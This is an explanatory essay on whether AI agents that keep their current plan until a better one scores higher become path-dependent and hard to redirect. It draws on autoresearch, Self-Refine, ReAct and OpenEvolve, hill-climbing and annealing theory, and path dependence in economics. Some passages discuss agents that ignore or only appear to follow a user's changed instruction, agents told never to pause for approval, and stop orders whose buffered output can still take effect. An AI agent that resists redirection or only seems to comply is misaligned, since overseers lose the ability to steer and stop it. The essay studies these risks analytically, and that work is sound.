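# Do agents that keep their current plan until a better one appears become hard to redirect?

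## The loop and the argument about it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, each time taking an action, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Partway through a long task, the agent usually has a plan, whether or not it has written it down, and eventually another plan turns up. How the agent responds affects the quality of its work and may affect how easily people can steer it.

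Suppose a coding agent is repairing a website's login because sessions end after a few minutes. It has decided to make sessions last longer and has edited two of the four files involved when it reads a log and sees another possible fix, which is to leave the session length alone and renew the session at every click. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), a proposal for scheduling the work of such agents, describes a similar case involving a bug in the code that checks users' identities. In that case, the agent writes one fix, runs the tests, and tries another only if the first fails. Its design gives it no way to express "try A or B, whichever works", and it leaves no record that its plan changed.

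A few terms make the situation easier to discuss. The *incumbent* is the plan the agent currently holds, here the longer session. The *challenger* is the alternative, renewal at every click. The *proposer* is the part of the agent that generates challengers, usually the language model itself. The *scorer* puts a value on a plan; for a coding agent it might count passing tests, or it might be the model's own opinion. Finally, the *acceptance rule* decides from the scores whether the challenger replaces the incumbent. Put together, they make a short program:

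```
incumbent = first_plan()
while time_remains():
    challenger = propose(incumbent)
    if score(challenger) > score(incumbent):
        incumbent = challenger
return incumbent
```

An agent that keeps its current plan until a better one appears is running a *keep-or-discard loop*. It tries one alternative at a time and adopts it only if it scores better than the current plan. Agents that do machine-learning research use a training run to score each alternative. *Rehearse* (2026) gives the standard version, in which the agent applies a change to a copy of the current state, trains, and commits the change if the metric improves or discards it if not. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) calls the same rule "commit-or-discard". The best-known example is probably autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Fortune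 (2026) reported that one user's copy ran 37 experiments overnight and improved performance by 19%.

Most of the loop's character sits in its fourth line. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, splits this kind of search into three steps, propose, evaluate and accept, and observes that the acceptance rule determines which algorithm one is running. Accept only strict improvements and the result is hill climbing, which comes to rest at a *local optimum*, a plan that beats every plan similar to it but is not necessarily the best available. Simulated annealing, an older method from optimisation, also accepts a worse challenger some of the time, with probability

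exp((challenger's score − incumbent's score) / T)

where T, the "temperature", falls as the search goes on. Suppose a challenger scores one point lower. At T = 1 it gets in about 37% of the time, and at T = 0.1 about once in 22,000 tries, by which stage the rule is hill climbing in all but name.

The loop also has a philosophical defence that does not depend on language models. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock considers an agent such as a planetary rover and combines everything it has decided to do but has not yet done into one "master plan". The agent should change the master plan exactly when the change raises the plan's expected value (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). In one example, a robot truck has a plan for getting petrol and then learns of a cheaper station. It has to add the new plan and delete the old one in a single change, since it can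 fill its tank only once.

Pollock gives two reasons why an agent can't simply find the best plan. First, an agent that tracks only 300 yes-or-no facts about the world faces 2^300 possible situations, roughly 10^90, and no agent could work out the best action for each. Second, outside small, closed problems, there may be no best plan, because any plan can be improved by adding another useful task. Delivering a document to office 1 may beat delivering it to office 2, but delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery beats both. Adding the recharging to the office 1 plan then produces a plan that is better still. So the agent should act on the best plan it has found so far and keep improving it. Pollock's rule guides the improvement but doesn't guarantee where it will end.

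### Two other procedures

Pollock's argument rules out comparing every possible plan. It does not rule out comparing three. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested what they call joint selection: a model writes three answers separately, then reads all three and names one. None of the three enters the comparison as the current plan. (Order can creep back in through small print. When the same researchers had models choose between two answers by majority vote, ties went to the earlier one, so the second could never displace it.)

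Joint selection is harder for an agent that acts on the world, because its actions change the world and it cannot run three attempts and keep the best. Yang and colleagues therefore had their agents compare plans before carrying out any of them. It is too late to do this for the login repair, because one of the candidates is already half built.

Judging all the candidates together did not reliably help either. Across five low-cost models and 100 programming tasks, joint selection scored 8.6 percentage points lower than answering once. Much of the loss came from runs in which the judging step returned no usable choice, because the procedure had no default for those cases. When Yang and colleagues re-scored the same candidates using the first non-empty one as the default, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points.

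The opposite extreme is to replace the old draft with the newest every time. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has a model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, then returns the last draft without checking that it is the best. The drafts improved on average. In a task that required sentences to include a long list of concepts, scores rose from 29.0 to 49.7 over three rounds. But on some tasks, such as inventing acronyms, a new draft could improve in one respect and get worse in another, so the researchers had the model score several aspects of each draft to help choose the output.

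Whether always replacing pays is a matter of simple accounting, which Yang and colleagues write out for revision in general. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)r − pd.

If 80% of first answers are right, and revision fixes 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones, revision adds six percentage points to accuracy and removes eight. Accuracy falls by two points, even though revision is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A keep-or-discard loop with a perfect scorer would keep the fixes and reject the spoiled answers, so accuracy would rise by six points. That gain is the loop's attraction, and it depends heavily on the scorer.

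Even a procedure that accepts every revision can leave the old draft in place, because something has to decide when to stop revising. A lenient critic keeps a draft in place about as well as a strict rule for accepting revisions does. Madaan and colleagues report that in 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on mathematics problems was that everything looked good, and accuracy hardly changed.

### What counts as bias

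*Incumbent-plan bias* is any advantage the current plan has beyond its real merit, where real merit already accounts for the actual effort and disruption of switching. Switching from the longer session to renewal at every click means undoing two files, running the tests again and perhaps explaining the change to a colleague who approved the first approach. If renewal at every click isn't better by enough to justify all that, the agent should carry on, and doing so isn't biased. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) applies an explicit penalty to each unit of difference between an old plan and its replacement, because other people and other agents have arranged their own work around the old one. If the penalty is high enough, repairing the old plan can be the right choice even when a new plan would otherwise be strictly better. Work already done should also count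 in the current plan's favor, but only for the effort it saves from now on.

An advantage beyond that can come from the acceptance rule, from the scores, or from the judge.

Because the loop compares plans with ">", the current plan wins every tie. This matters little when scores are finely graded, but if the scorer only counts passing tests, two fixes that pass every test are tied, and the cleaner one loses if it arrived later. A designer can also require a new plan to beat the current one by some margin. A margin equal to the actual loss from switching doesn't bias the agent toward its current plan, but a larger one does.

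A fair rule for choosing between plans can still rely on unfair scores. The current plan may have scored well by luck, or before a colleague changed the code around it. *PEAR* (2026), on automated research for industrial search engines, points out that traffic on such systems keeps shifting, so results from two experiments may not be comparable. These errors can equally favour a new plan.

Many plans have no test suite, so a person or a model has to judge which is better. That judge may show *status quo bias*, the tendency to choose an option more often because it is the existing one, which psychologists and economists have studied in people for decades. Or it may show *choice-supportive bias*, the tendency to rate an option more highly because one chose it oneself. This second bias is possible wherever the same model writes and judges, as in both of the studies of revision above. One can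 test the judge by presenting the same two plans twice, with the labels "current" and "proposed" swapped. If the judgement follows the label, the fault is in the judge, and taking fresh measurements or rewriting the acceptance rule will not remove it.

The proposer is deliberately left off this list because it doesn't affect bias as defined here. A proposer that offers only small variations on the incumbent gives the incumbent no advantage in the comparisons that take place. But it matters a lot to where the loop ends up, because it keeps distant rivals from being compared at all.

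### Three kinds of redirection

*Redirection* is an outside instruction that changes an agent's plan or goal, or tells it to stop. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, describes the agent working on its own while the user can "watch, redirect, or step away entirely". The word "redirect" covers quite different kinds of instructions.

A developer might propose *a new plan for the same goal*, such as still fixing the login, but by renewing the session. In the loop, this is one more challenger, though it comes from outside, and it matters a good deal whether the agent adopts it because a user asked or only if it scores better than the current plan. Anthropic's tips for heavy users of Claude Code avoid this comparison. When a task starts to go wrong, Anthropic advises going back to planning and making a new plan rather than correcting the old one along the way.

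The developer might instead set *a new goal*, telling the agent to leave the login because the payment page is down. The incumbent plan's score then measures only how well it serves the old goal. New goals vary in how much of the old plan still works. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents with three sorts of message: an addition to the request, a revision of something mistaken in it, or the retraction of a detail. All three count as new goals here because they change what the user wants. As a baseline, the researchers also took agents that never received the message and graded them against the user's final request. When the message was a revision, most of these agents almost never succeeded. When it was a retraction, they did much better, since the original plan often satisfied the looser request. An agent that ignores a retraction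 can therefore appear to have followed it, so a fair test of redirection needs an instruction that the old plan would not satisfy.

The remaining kind, *an order to stop*, brings no alternative plan, so the acceptance rule has nothing to compare. It may also bypass the agent's deliberation entirely. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that the servers that run language-model agents handle a changed instruction by aborting the old requests and submitting new ones. Even then, the old run can have output waiting in a buffer and work outstanding elsewhere, and someone has to make sure that neither takes effect.

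### The argument

The worry about the loop can be put as three premises.

1. Many AI agents run a keep-or-discard loop.
2. The loop makes outcomes *path-dependent*: the final plan depends on the starting plan or on the order in which alternatives arrived.
3. A path-dependent agent is hard to redirect.

If all three hold, many AI agents are hard to redirect.

Premise 1 would be false if most agents in use had no distinct plan, or changed plans without comparing scores. Premise 2 would be false if the loop reached the same final plan regardless of where it started and the order in which challengers came. Premise 3 would be false if agents whose final plans depend heavily on where they started still changed course promptly when told to.

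The premises need different kinds of evidence. *PEAR* calls the keep-if-better rule a common mechanism in automated research, but that is a small part of what agents do, so premise 1 also requires looking at how people build other agents. Premise 2 is largely theoretical, and the theory is older than AI agents. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several sets of axioms for choice procedures in which the path doesn't affect the outcome. Premise 3 requires the largest inference, from where a search ends without interference to what happens when somebody intervenes.

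None of the argument's premises is about bias. An agent with a fair rule, accurate scores and an impartial judge can still get stuck on a local optimum that a different starting plan would have avoided. A biased agent can reach the same plan from every start if it always gets to consider the best plan and that plan beats the others by more than the bias. The word "redirect" is also ambiguous, because an agent might keep its plan against every suggestion and still halt as soon as someone tells it to stop.

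## Which AI agents keep a current plan

Premise 1 was that many AI agents run a keep-or-discard loop. Testing it requires checking what each main design keeps, what it scores and what makes it switch. Some well-known designs keep a plan but never score it, while others score everything without settling on a single plan.

### Autoresearch and its descendants

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, released in March 2026, is the closest match to the short program in the previous section. Karpathy (2026) describes three files. Nobody edits the one that prepares the data and measures the results. The agent edits train.py, which contains a small language model and the code that trains it. The human edits program.md, which holds the agent's instructions in ordinary English. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes and then measures its validation bits per byte, which is the average number of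 bits it needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on, so lower is better. Because the training time is fixed, experiments are comparable whatever the agent changed, and the agent runs about 100 of them in a night.

The current plan is therefore one version of one file. The agent saves each attempt with git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. If the score improves, the agent starts its next attempt from the new version. If not, it restores the previous one. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which applies the method to medical AI, gives its agent very similar instructions. The agent must log every run in a file that git doesn't track, so the log keeps a record of each discarded change after the code is reset. It also must not pause to ask whether it should continue, so anyone who wants to redirect it has to interrupt it.

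The acceptance rule is a sentence that a language model reads and applies, which leaves some room for judgement. The clinical instructions are to keep a change that performs equally well with simpler code, so a new version can replace the current one without performing better. Karpathy warns in his instructions that a tiny gain is probably not worth twenty lines of ugly code. In effect, the more ugly code a change adds, the larger its gain must be to replace the current version. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compares autoresearch with five other research agents on the same tasks, describes the rule in its strict form, with no exception for simpler code.

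The best-known results come from Karpathy's own use of the loop. In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. The newsletter Latent Space gives about the same counts, and adds that the gains from the 20 changes added up and carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. If the loop kept only those 20 changes, the current version stayed in place after 97% of the experiments, but the loop may also have kept changes that didn't carry over.

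Karpathy's repository confirms the effect on speed. His nanochat project, for training small language models cheaply, tracks how long a machine with eight H100 GPUs takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on a set of 22 tests. nanochat's *Leaderboard* has that time falling from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on 9 March 2026, a cut of 11%, and credits all the improvements behind it to "a private version of autoresearch". The public code is thus a relative of what set the record. The improved recipe needed less data: Karpathy launched the run with the same command as the previous record, except that it trained on 8.7 tokens (word fragments) per parameter where the earlier run had used 9.5. None of this makes the loop the best way to tune a model. The best older automatic methods did at least as well when Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared them on Karpathy's task in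 *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*

The method soon spread beyond training language models. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant to make Liquid, the company's software for filling in web page templates, 53% faster. *RoboPhD* (2026) includes a version for any artifact that a program can score, with the same keep-or-discard choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the research loop among its patterns for building agents and attributes its success to using a single number as the score, which makes it clear whether the result improved.

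Some of the successors depend less on the incumbent. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (September 2026), the agent writes a complete new training script each time, but always with the full text of the current best script in its context. Another model supplies one change of strategy, but only when progress has stalled. In *Athanor* (October 2026), a team of agents shares one record of checkpoints, measurements and notes, which each agent reads before deciding what to run next. The published loop has no step that compares a new candidate with the current best, so if these agents have an incumbent, it is whatever each of them considers the best starting point. Karpathy already had a similar aim in March, according to Kahn, who quotes him as wanting to emulate "a research community" instead of a single PhD student.

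### Revising the latest attempt

Older designs for getting a model to improve its own work mostly don't check whether a new draft is better than the one it replaces. Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) returns its last draft without this check. Its prompt does include every earlier draft and criticism so that the model can learn from its mistakes, and the model could copy back a better draft. Madaan and colleagues illustrate revision with a person who softens "Send me the data ASAP" into a polite request. If a third draft of that request left out the data and the critic didn't flag the omission, Self-Refine would return that draft.

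In Reflexion, also from 2023, an agent that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong, then retries the whole task with the note in its context. The agent does not default to the failed plan on the next attempt, though the model may produce it again.

Some newer designs use a separate model for the criticism. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a coding agent gets one bug, its own copy of the code, and up to 20 steps to produce a patch that passes the tests. A second agent then reviews the patch. The search ends with the first patch that meets the threshold for acceptance. In the login repair, the longer session would be accepted if it came first and passed, and the agent would never check whether renewal at every click was better.

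### Plans in the transcript

Many step-by-step agents descend from ReAct (2023), in which a model reasons in words, acts, and reads the result before choosing its next action. Plan-then-execute agents, such as Plan-and-Act (2025), write a complete plan first and repair it when something goes wrong.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares a ReAct-style agent with a plan-then-execute agent. In one task, the agent has to fetch a coin from a known room in a nine-room building, but doesn't know how the rooms connect. The ReAct-style agent plans only from what it has observed, perhaps as far as the next unexplored room, and plans again when it gets there. The plan-then-execute agent guesses the missing connections, writes out a full route to the coin and follows it until a move fails, then makes a new plan from where it is. Both agents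 can see everything they have tried, including the failures, but neither has a step that scores its current route against another one.

In the login repair, the two designs would behave differently if the agent found a possible second fix in the log. The ReAct-style agent might switch to renewal at once, or it might remark on the idea and carry on editing, because both plans are text in its context and no code chooses between them. A strict plan-then-execute agent would go on to edit the third and fourth files, because it considers alternatives only after its plan fails. That makes it slower to consider replacing its plan than autoresearch, whose keep-or-discard loop tests alternatives even while the incumbent is working well.

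Many agent designs are less strict about keeping the current plan. Huang and colleagues tried hybrids with an adjustable degree of commitment to a plan. They also point to planners such as LATS (2024), which search over several possible futures before committing to the next action.

### Keeping several candidates

Best-of-n sampling, which people have used with language models since at least 2021, has no incumbent in any useful sense. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) defines it as making n independent attempts and returning the one with the highest score. A program could do this the way a keep-or-discard loop does, by storing the best attempt so far and replacing it only when a new one scores higher. But each attempt starts from scratch, so the best attempt so far doesn't affect the content of later ones, whereas in autoresearch every new candidate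 is an edit of the incumbent.

Tree search is a middle course, in which the agent keeps its earlier attempts and can branch from any of them. The first version of The AI Scientist (2024), an automated research system, listed ideas and pursued each one regardless of how the others turned out. The second version (2025) instead uses a tree search that extends the best-scoring attempt at each stage. AIDE (2025), an agent for machine-learning engineering, also improves the best working program it has, but with some probability it goes back to a broken one and tries to repair it. The best program in AIDE's tree acts much like an incumbent, but a failed challenger stays in the tree, whereas autoresearch would have deleted its code.

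AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, keeps a whole population of programs, which a language model modifies. Zou, Lam and colleagues tested OpenEvolve, an open-source system that follows AlphaEvolve's published design. OpenEvolve divides its programs among several "islands". Each island sorts its programs into a five-by-five grid by code length and by how much they differ from other programs, and each cell keeps only its best program. If the best program anywhere scores 90 and a new one scores 60, Autoresearch would discard the new one. OpenEvolve compares the new program only with the one already in its cell, and if that one scores 55, the new program replaces it.

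So OpenEvolve contains many small keep-or-discard contests, up to 25 on each island, and no single program determines what comes next. It chooses the program to modify from an archive of top performers 70% of the time, at random from the island 20% of the time, and from the island but favouring better programs 10% of the time. Top programs also occasionally move between neighbouring islands. *EvoX* (2026) describes searches of this type as adding every candidate to a database, from which a search strategy picks what to modify next. EvoX also improves the strategy during the run.

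An agent is a keep-or-discard loop only if it generates each new proposal from its best result so far and discards any proposal that fails to beat it. Having a best result is not enough, because all these systems have one. Zou, Lam and colleagues, for example, took the best-scoring program from each of their six agents at the end of a run, whatever its search method.

### How far the premise holds

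In the table, an incumbent is explicit if the design stores it as a distinct object, such as a file or a written plan, and gives it a special role. It is implicit if it only stays in the agent's context or working files.

| Design | Incumbent | Acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch (2026) | Explicit: the current training file | Keep the new version if the validation score improves |
| Test-and-fix loop (2026 example) | Implicit: the patch in progress | Stop at the first patch that passes the tests, then review it |
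| Self-Refine (2023) | Implicit: the latest draft | Always accept the new draft, until the critic is satisfied or the rounds run out |
| Reflexion (2023) | Implicit: notes on earlier failures | Make a new attempt after each failure |
| ReAct (2023) | Implicit: any plan in the transcript | None; the model chooses again at every step |
| Plan-and-Act (2025) | Explicit: the written plan | None based on scores; repair the plan when execution goes wrong |
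| Best-of-n (2021 or earlier) | None | Return the highest-scoring of n attempts |
| AIDE (2025) | Explicit: the best program in a tree | Work from the new program if it scores best; keep the others |
| AlphaEvolve family (2025) | Many: in OpenEvolve, one per cell of a grid | Replace the program in the same cell if the new one is better |

Taken strictly, premise 1 is true of one class of agents, those that improve a program or another artifact against an automatic score. Safdar and Saadeldin's research agent also belongs to this class. It keeps a "champion" and tries to beat it by changing one variable at a time. The class could grow a good deal, because Karpathy's only condition for using this method, as Kahn quotes him, is a metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". Somebody has written down the rule these agents use to accept a change, in code or in English, so anyone can check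 whether it favours the current version.

Many tasks people give general-purpose agents have no such metric. A ReAct-style agent keeps its plan only in the sense that the plan stays in the text and may continue to influence what the model does next. The model might stick to the plan or drop it at the first suggestion, and reading the *scaffold*, the program around the model that supplies its tools, memory and control flow, won't show which. Finding out requires offering the agent a better plan halfway through a task and seeing what it does. None of the works above reports how many agents of each design are in use, but most of the designs that resemble an ordinary assistant at work have no scored comparison.

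This limits what premise 2 can show. The theory of hill climbing is about procedures that compare scores, so it applies directly to autoresearch and closely related agents. It is much less useful for understanding an agent whose plan remains in place because it is still in the transcript.

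## When the order of proposals decides the outcome

In the simplest setting, premise 2 is false. Suppose there are finitely many plans, the scorer gives each one an exact score that never changes, no two plans tie, and the proposer eventually offers every plan. Then a keep-or-discard loop ends with the best plan, regardless of which plan it started with or the order in which the others arrived.

The reason is that the incumbent is always the best plan the agent has seen. This is trivially true at the start, when the agent has seen only one. After that, a challenger that beats the incumbent also beats everything that came earlier, and a challenger that loses leaves the best plan in place. By the time the agent has seen every plan, the incumbent is the best of them all. In symbols, if the plans arrive with scores s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the incumbent's score after n plans is

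max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

and the largest of a set of numbers is the same in any order. Programmers call this a running maximum.

When options tie, their order can affect which one is chosen. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study procedures that choose one option from a list. They call a procedure partition-independent if cutting the list in two, choosing from each part and then choosing between the two winners always gives the same result as going through the whole list. Two agents could then split a search without changing its outcome. Rubinstein and Salant prove that a procedure has this property exactly when it picks a top-ranked option from a fixed ranking and uses list order only to settle ties, in favour of either the earliest or the latest tied option. A loop that replaces its current option only when a new one scores strictly higher (">") keeps the earliest.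 Order can affect more than ties only if one of the other assumptions fails.

### Proposals close to the incumbent

The least realistic assumption is that the proposer offers every plan. Karpathy's autoresearch agent proposes edits to its current version, and its results fit that process. If 700 unrelated plans arrived in random order, the nth would have a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so on average a new best would appear 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/700 times, or about seven. The agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, which is easier to explain if each one built on the ones before.

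Take ten plans in a row, and suppose the proposer only ever offers a plan next to the incumbent.

| Plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Final score if the loop starts here | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 or 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A loop that starts at plan 1 moves to plan 2 and then to plan 3, where it stays. Plan 3 is a local optimum because both its neighbours score lower. Plans 1 to 5 make up its *basin*, the set of starting plans from which the loop is certain to end there. Plans 7 to 10 are the basin of plan 9, the best plan in the row. Plan 6 is worse than both its neighbours, so the agent moves to whichever the proposer offers first and can never come back. If the start is random and each neighbour of plan 6 is equally likely to come first, the loop ends at plan 3, the lower peak,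 55% of the time. Premise 2 is true here, and only the proposer has changed.

The login repair could have the same problem. At first, sessions are short and nothing renews them, so users lose their work. Lengthening the session helps, and so does renewing it at every click. But doing both might be worse than doing either, because someone who walks away from a shared computer would stay logged in for hours. Suppose the best design is short sessions with renewal. If an agent lengthens the session first, adding renewal would then make things worse, and shortening the session again would bring back the bug. The agent would have to make both changes at once to reach the best design.

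Interactions of this sort create separate peaks. In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, Levinthal models organisations whose attributes jointly affect performance. He finds that an organisation's founding form has a lasting effect on its later form, because its starting position influences which peak it discovers. If each attribute contributed separately, an organisation could reach the top from any starting position by improving one attribute at a time.

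Whether a plan is a local optimum also depends on how far the proposer can reach. In the row of ten, a proposer that can move up to five places can get from plan 3 to plan 8, so the agent no longer gets stuck at the lower peak. With a limit of four places, it still does. Occasional long jumps also let the agent escape. If one proposal in ten is drawn at random from the whole row, an agent at plan 3 has a 3% chance in each round of drawing one of the three better plans, so it escapes after about 33 rounds on average. A language model can suggest a complete rewrite as easily as a small edit, so the theory can't determine how local its proposals are.

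The 55% figure depends on this example, in which the worse peak has the bigger basin. Pakanati (2015) examined three kinds of model landscape used to study evolution and found that higher peaks tended to have larger basins. If the plans available to an agent follow the same pattern, a random start will usually do better than it does here.

### Stopping early

An agent that can reach every plan may still run out of time before considering them all. If it has considered n of N plans in random order, its current plan is the best of all N with probability n/N. With three plans out of ten, that is 30%, although there is a 71% chance that the agent has found one of the top three. It can't choose any of the plans it hasn't considered, however good they are. If the proposer instead tends to suggest the same few plans first, the agent will repeatedly choose one of those without comparing it with the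 rest.

People who can't examine every option don't sample evenly either. Rubinstein and Salant asked students to imagine editing a law journal with seven arbitrarily numbered papers and time to read only three. Of the 131 who answered, 79% would have read paper 1 and 14% paper 5. The most common choice, made by 39%, was to read papers 1, 2 and 3. The students would usually have missed an excellent paper 5, even if they judged every paper they read perfectly.

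Some procedures stop because of what they have found. *Satisficing*, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, means taking the first option that is good enough. A coding agent that submits the first patch to pass its tests is satisficing. Rubinstein and Salant show that this rule is partition-independent, because it treats all satisfactory options as tied and chooses among them by order.

Another rule in their paper stops at the first decline. Reading the row of ten from left to right, an agent with this rule sees 2, 4, 6 and then 5, and returns the plan that scored 6. Reading from right to left, it sees 8, 9 and then 7, and returns the plan that scored 9, the best in the row. A running maximum over the whole row finds the best plan from either end. In *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, Salant measures a rule's complexity by the number of internal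 states a simple machine needs to carry it out, and proves more generally that any rule less complex than choosing the best option is sensitive to how the options are presented.

### Requiring a margin

Suppose an agent switches plans only when a new plan scores higher than its current one by more than some margin d. Rubinstein and Salant describe this as adding a bonus to the stored option before each comparison. Let plans A, B and C score 10, 10.6 and 11.2, and let d = 1. If they arrive in that order, the agent keeps A over B, which is only 0.6 better, then switches to C, which is 1.2 better. If B arrives first, the agent keeps it, because A is worse and C is only 0.6 better, so it ends with a worse plan than if it had started with A, the worst of the three.

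The presence of A changes the result even though A is never chosen. Rubinstein and Salant prove that if a procedure is partition-independent, deleting an option it did not choose never changes its choice. The loop with a margin lacks this property, because it chooses C from the list A, B, C but chooses B once A is deleted.

However long the list, though, the final plan scores within d of the best plan the agent has seen. To prove this, let M be the best plan's score. If the agent started with that plan or adopted it, the agent still has it at the end, because no other plan scored higher. If the agent turned it down, the incumbent at that moment scored at least M − d. The incumbent's score never falls, since the agent switches only to plans with higher scores, so the final plan also scores at least M − d.

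The guarantee covers only plans the agent has seen, and when proposals are local, a margin reduces how many it sees. Set d = 2 in the row of ten and start at plan 1. The only neighbour is exactly 2 points better, which is not enough, so the agent stays there. Its plan is within 2 points of the best it has seen but 7 points short of the best there is. The agent now never moves from eight of the ten starting plans, and if it starts at plan 6 or 7, it gets only as far as plan 8. A margin can therefore prevent a large improvement that requires many small steps. Karpathy's advice to reject tiny gains that need a lot of ugly code carries this risk. Rejecting each change may be right on its own, but the agent may then miss a much better version that it could have reached only through many such changes.

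People who consider options one at a time seem to favour early ones. In an experiment by Liu and Simonson, described by Rubinstein and Salant, participants chose between two products, then saw eight more in turn and decided each time whether to switch. Among those who went on to buy, about 14% bought the first product and 18% the second, compared with 10% each if purchases had been spread evenly. Participants may have given extra weight to their current choice, but they may also have lost interest in the later products.

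### Restarts and annealing

The simplest remedy for a local optimum is to run the loop several times from random starting plans and keep the best result. In the row of ten, each run misses the higher peak with probability 0.55, so k independent runs all miss it with probability

0.55^k

which is 5% for five runs and about 0.25% for ten. With only ten plans, an agent might as well try them all. In larger problems, the value of restarts depends on how much of the space leads to the best peak. If one starting plan in a thousand does, the agent needs about 3,000 restarts for a 95% chance of finding it.

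This method does especially badly on plans with many parts. Suppose a plan has ten independent parts, each with the same ten options as the row. A run ends with the best option in any given part 45% of the time, but in all ten parts only about once in 2,900 runs. In *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, the paper that made annealing popular, Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) expected repeated random restarts to run into similar limits in large problems.

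Simulated annealing can leave a local optimum without a restart, because it accepts a loss of L with probability exp(−L/T). To get from plan 3 to the higher peak, an agent has to accept losses of 1, 2 and 2 on the way down to plan 6. If the proposer offers the right neighbour each time, the chance of accepting all three in a row is

exp(−1/T) × exp(−2/T) × exp(−2/T) = exp(−5/T)

so only the total depth of the valley counts. At T = 2 the chance is about 8%, at T = 1 it is 0.7%, and at T = 0.5 it is one in 22,000. Going back from plan 9 means losing 8 points, which is rarer at any temperature. In the long run, an agent at a constant temperature of 1 therefore spends about 20 times as long at plan 9 as at plan 3. A lower temperature makes this preference stronger but also makes the crossing slower, which is why the usual method starts hot and cools down.

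*Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992) explains a theorem by Bruce Hajek that gives exactly how slowly the agent must cool. If the temperature at step t is c/ln t, the chance of crossing a valley of depth 5 at that step is roughly t^(−5/c). The sum of these chances over all steps grows without limit only if c is at least 5, and in that case the probability that the agent is at the best plan tends to 1. If c is smaller, the agent may cool too fast and stay at the lower peak for good. With c = 5, the temperature takes about 22,000 steps to fall to 0.5. At five minutes per experiment, as in autoresearch, that is 76 days for a row of ten plans.

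Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis acknowledge that such theorems reveal little about speed. The theory they review can't show that annealing is better than trying every plan, and it gives no convincing reason to lower the temperature instead of holding it constant. Some special cases are more encouraging, including another of Hajek's examples, a problem made of many identical independent parts. There, annealing at a well-chosen temperature beats random restarts because it can repair one part without restarting the others.

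In practice people cool much faster than the theorem requires, with mixed results. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis report tests on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Annealing consistently beat repeated hill climbing that changed two or three links of the route at a time, but it consistently lost to the Lin–Kernighan algorithm, which decides at each step how many links to change. On that problem, at least, making the proposals more flexible helped more than sometimes accepting a worse route.

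The keep-or-discard loop needs no separate record of the best plan, because its current plan is always the best so far. Annealing can move to a worse plan, so Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis recommend recording the best one separately. The agent can then explore a poor plan without losing a good one.

### When adoption itself adds value

Economists who write about path dependence usually have a different mechanism in mind. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, uses the term for sequences of events in which remote and even accidental causes have an important influence on the outcome. In his example, the typewriter keyboard, each choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely. Touch typing began on QWERTY machines, so employers bought the keyboard that trained typists knew, and new typists learned the one that employers had bought.

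Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, models this as people choosing one at a time, in random order, between technologies A and B. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a numerical example. At first, half the people get a value of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for the next adopter. While the two are close, everyone chooses their own favourite, so the lead shifts at random. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even the people who naturally prefer B do better with A, so B never gains another adopter. Either technology can win, depending on the order in which the early adopters happen to choose.

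The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Puffert's examples, taken from Arthur's later work, everyone has the same tastes. A pays the first adopter 10 and B pays 4, but B's payoff grows three times as fast with each adoption and would overtake A's after 30 adoptions. Everyone chooses A because each person looks only at the present payoff. After 90 adoptions, A pays 19, while B would have paid 31 after the same number. The order of adopters doesn't matter here because they are all alike.

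Puffert also describes the reply of the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who argue that people with foresight can avoid such traps. For example, the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. They also cite studies in which the advantage of the Dvorak keyboard, QWERTY's best-known rival, was at most 2% to 6%, so QWERTY may not be a real example of a market stuck with a bad standard, though it is the most famous one. Puffert answers that foresight is often poor when a technology is new, which is when people make the early choices.

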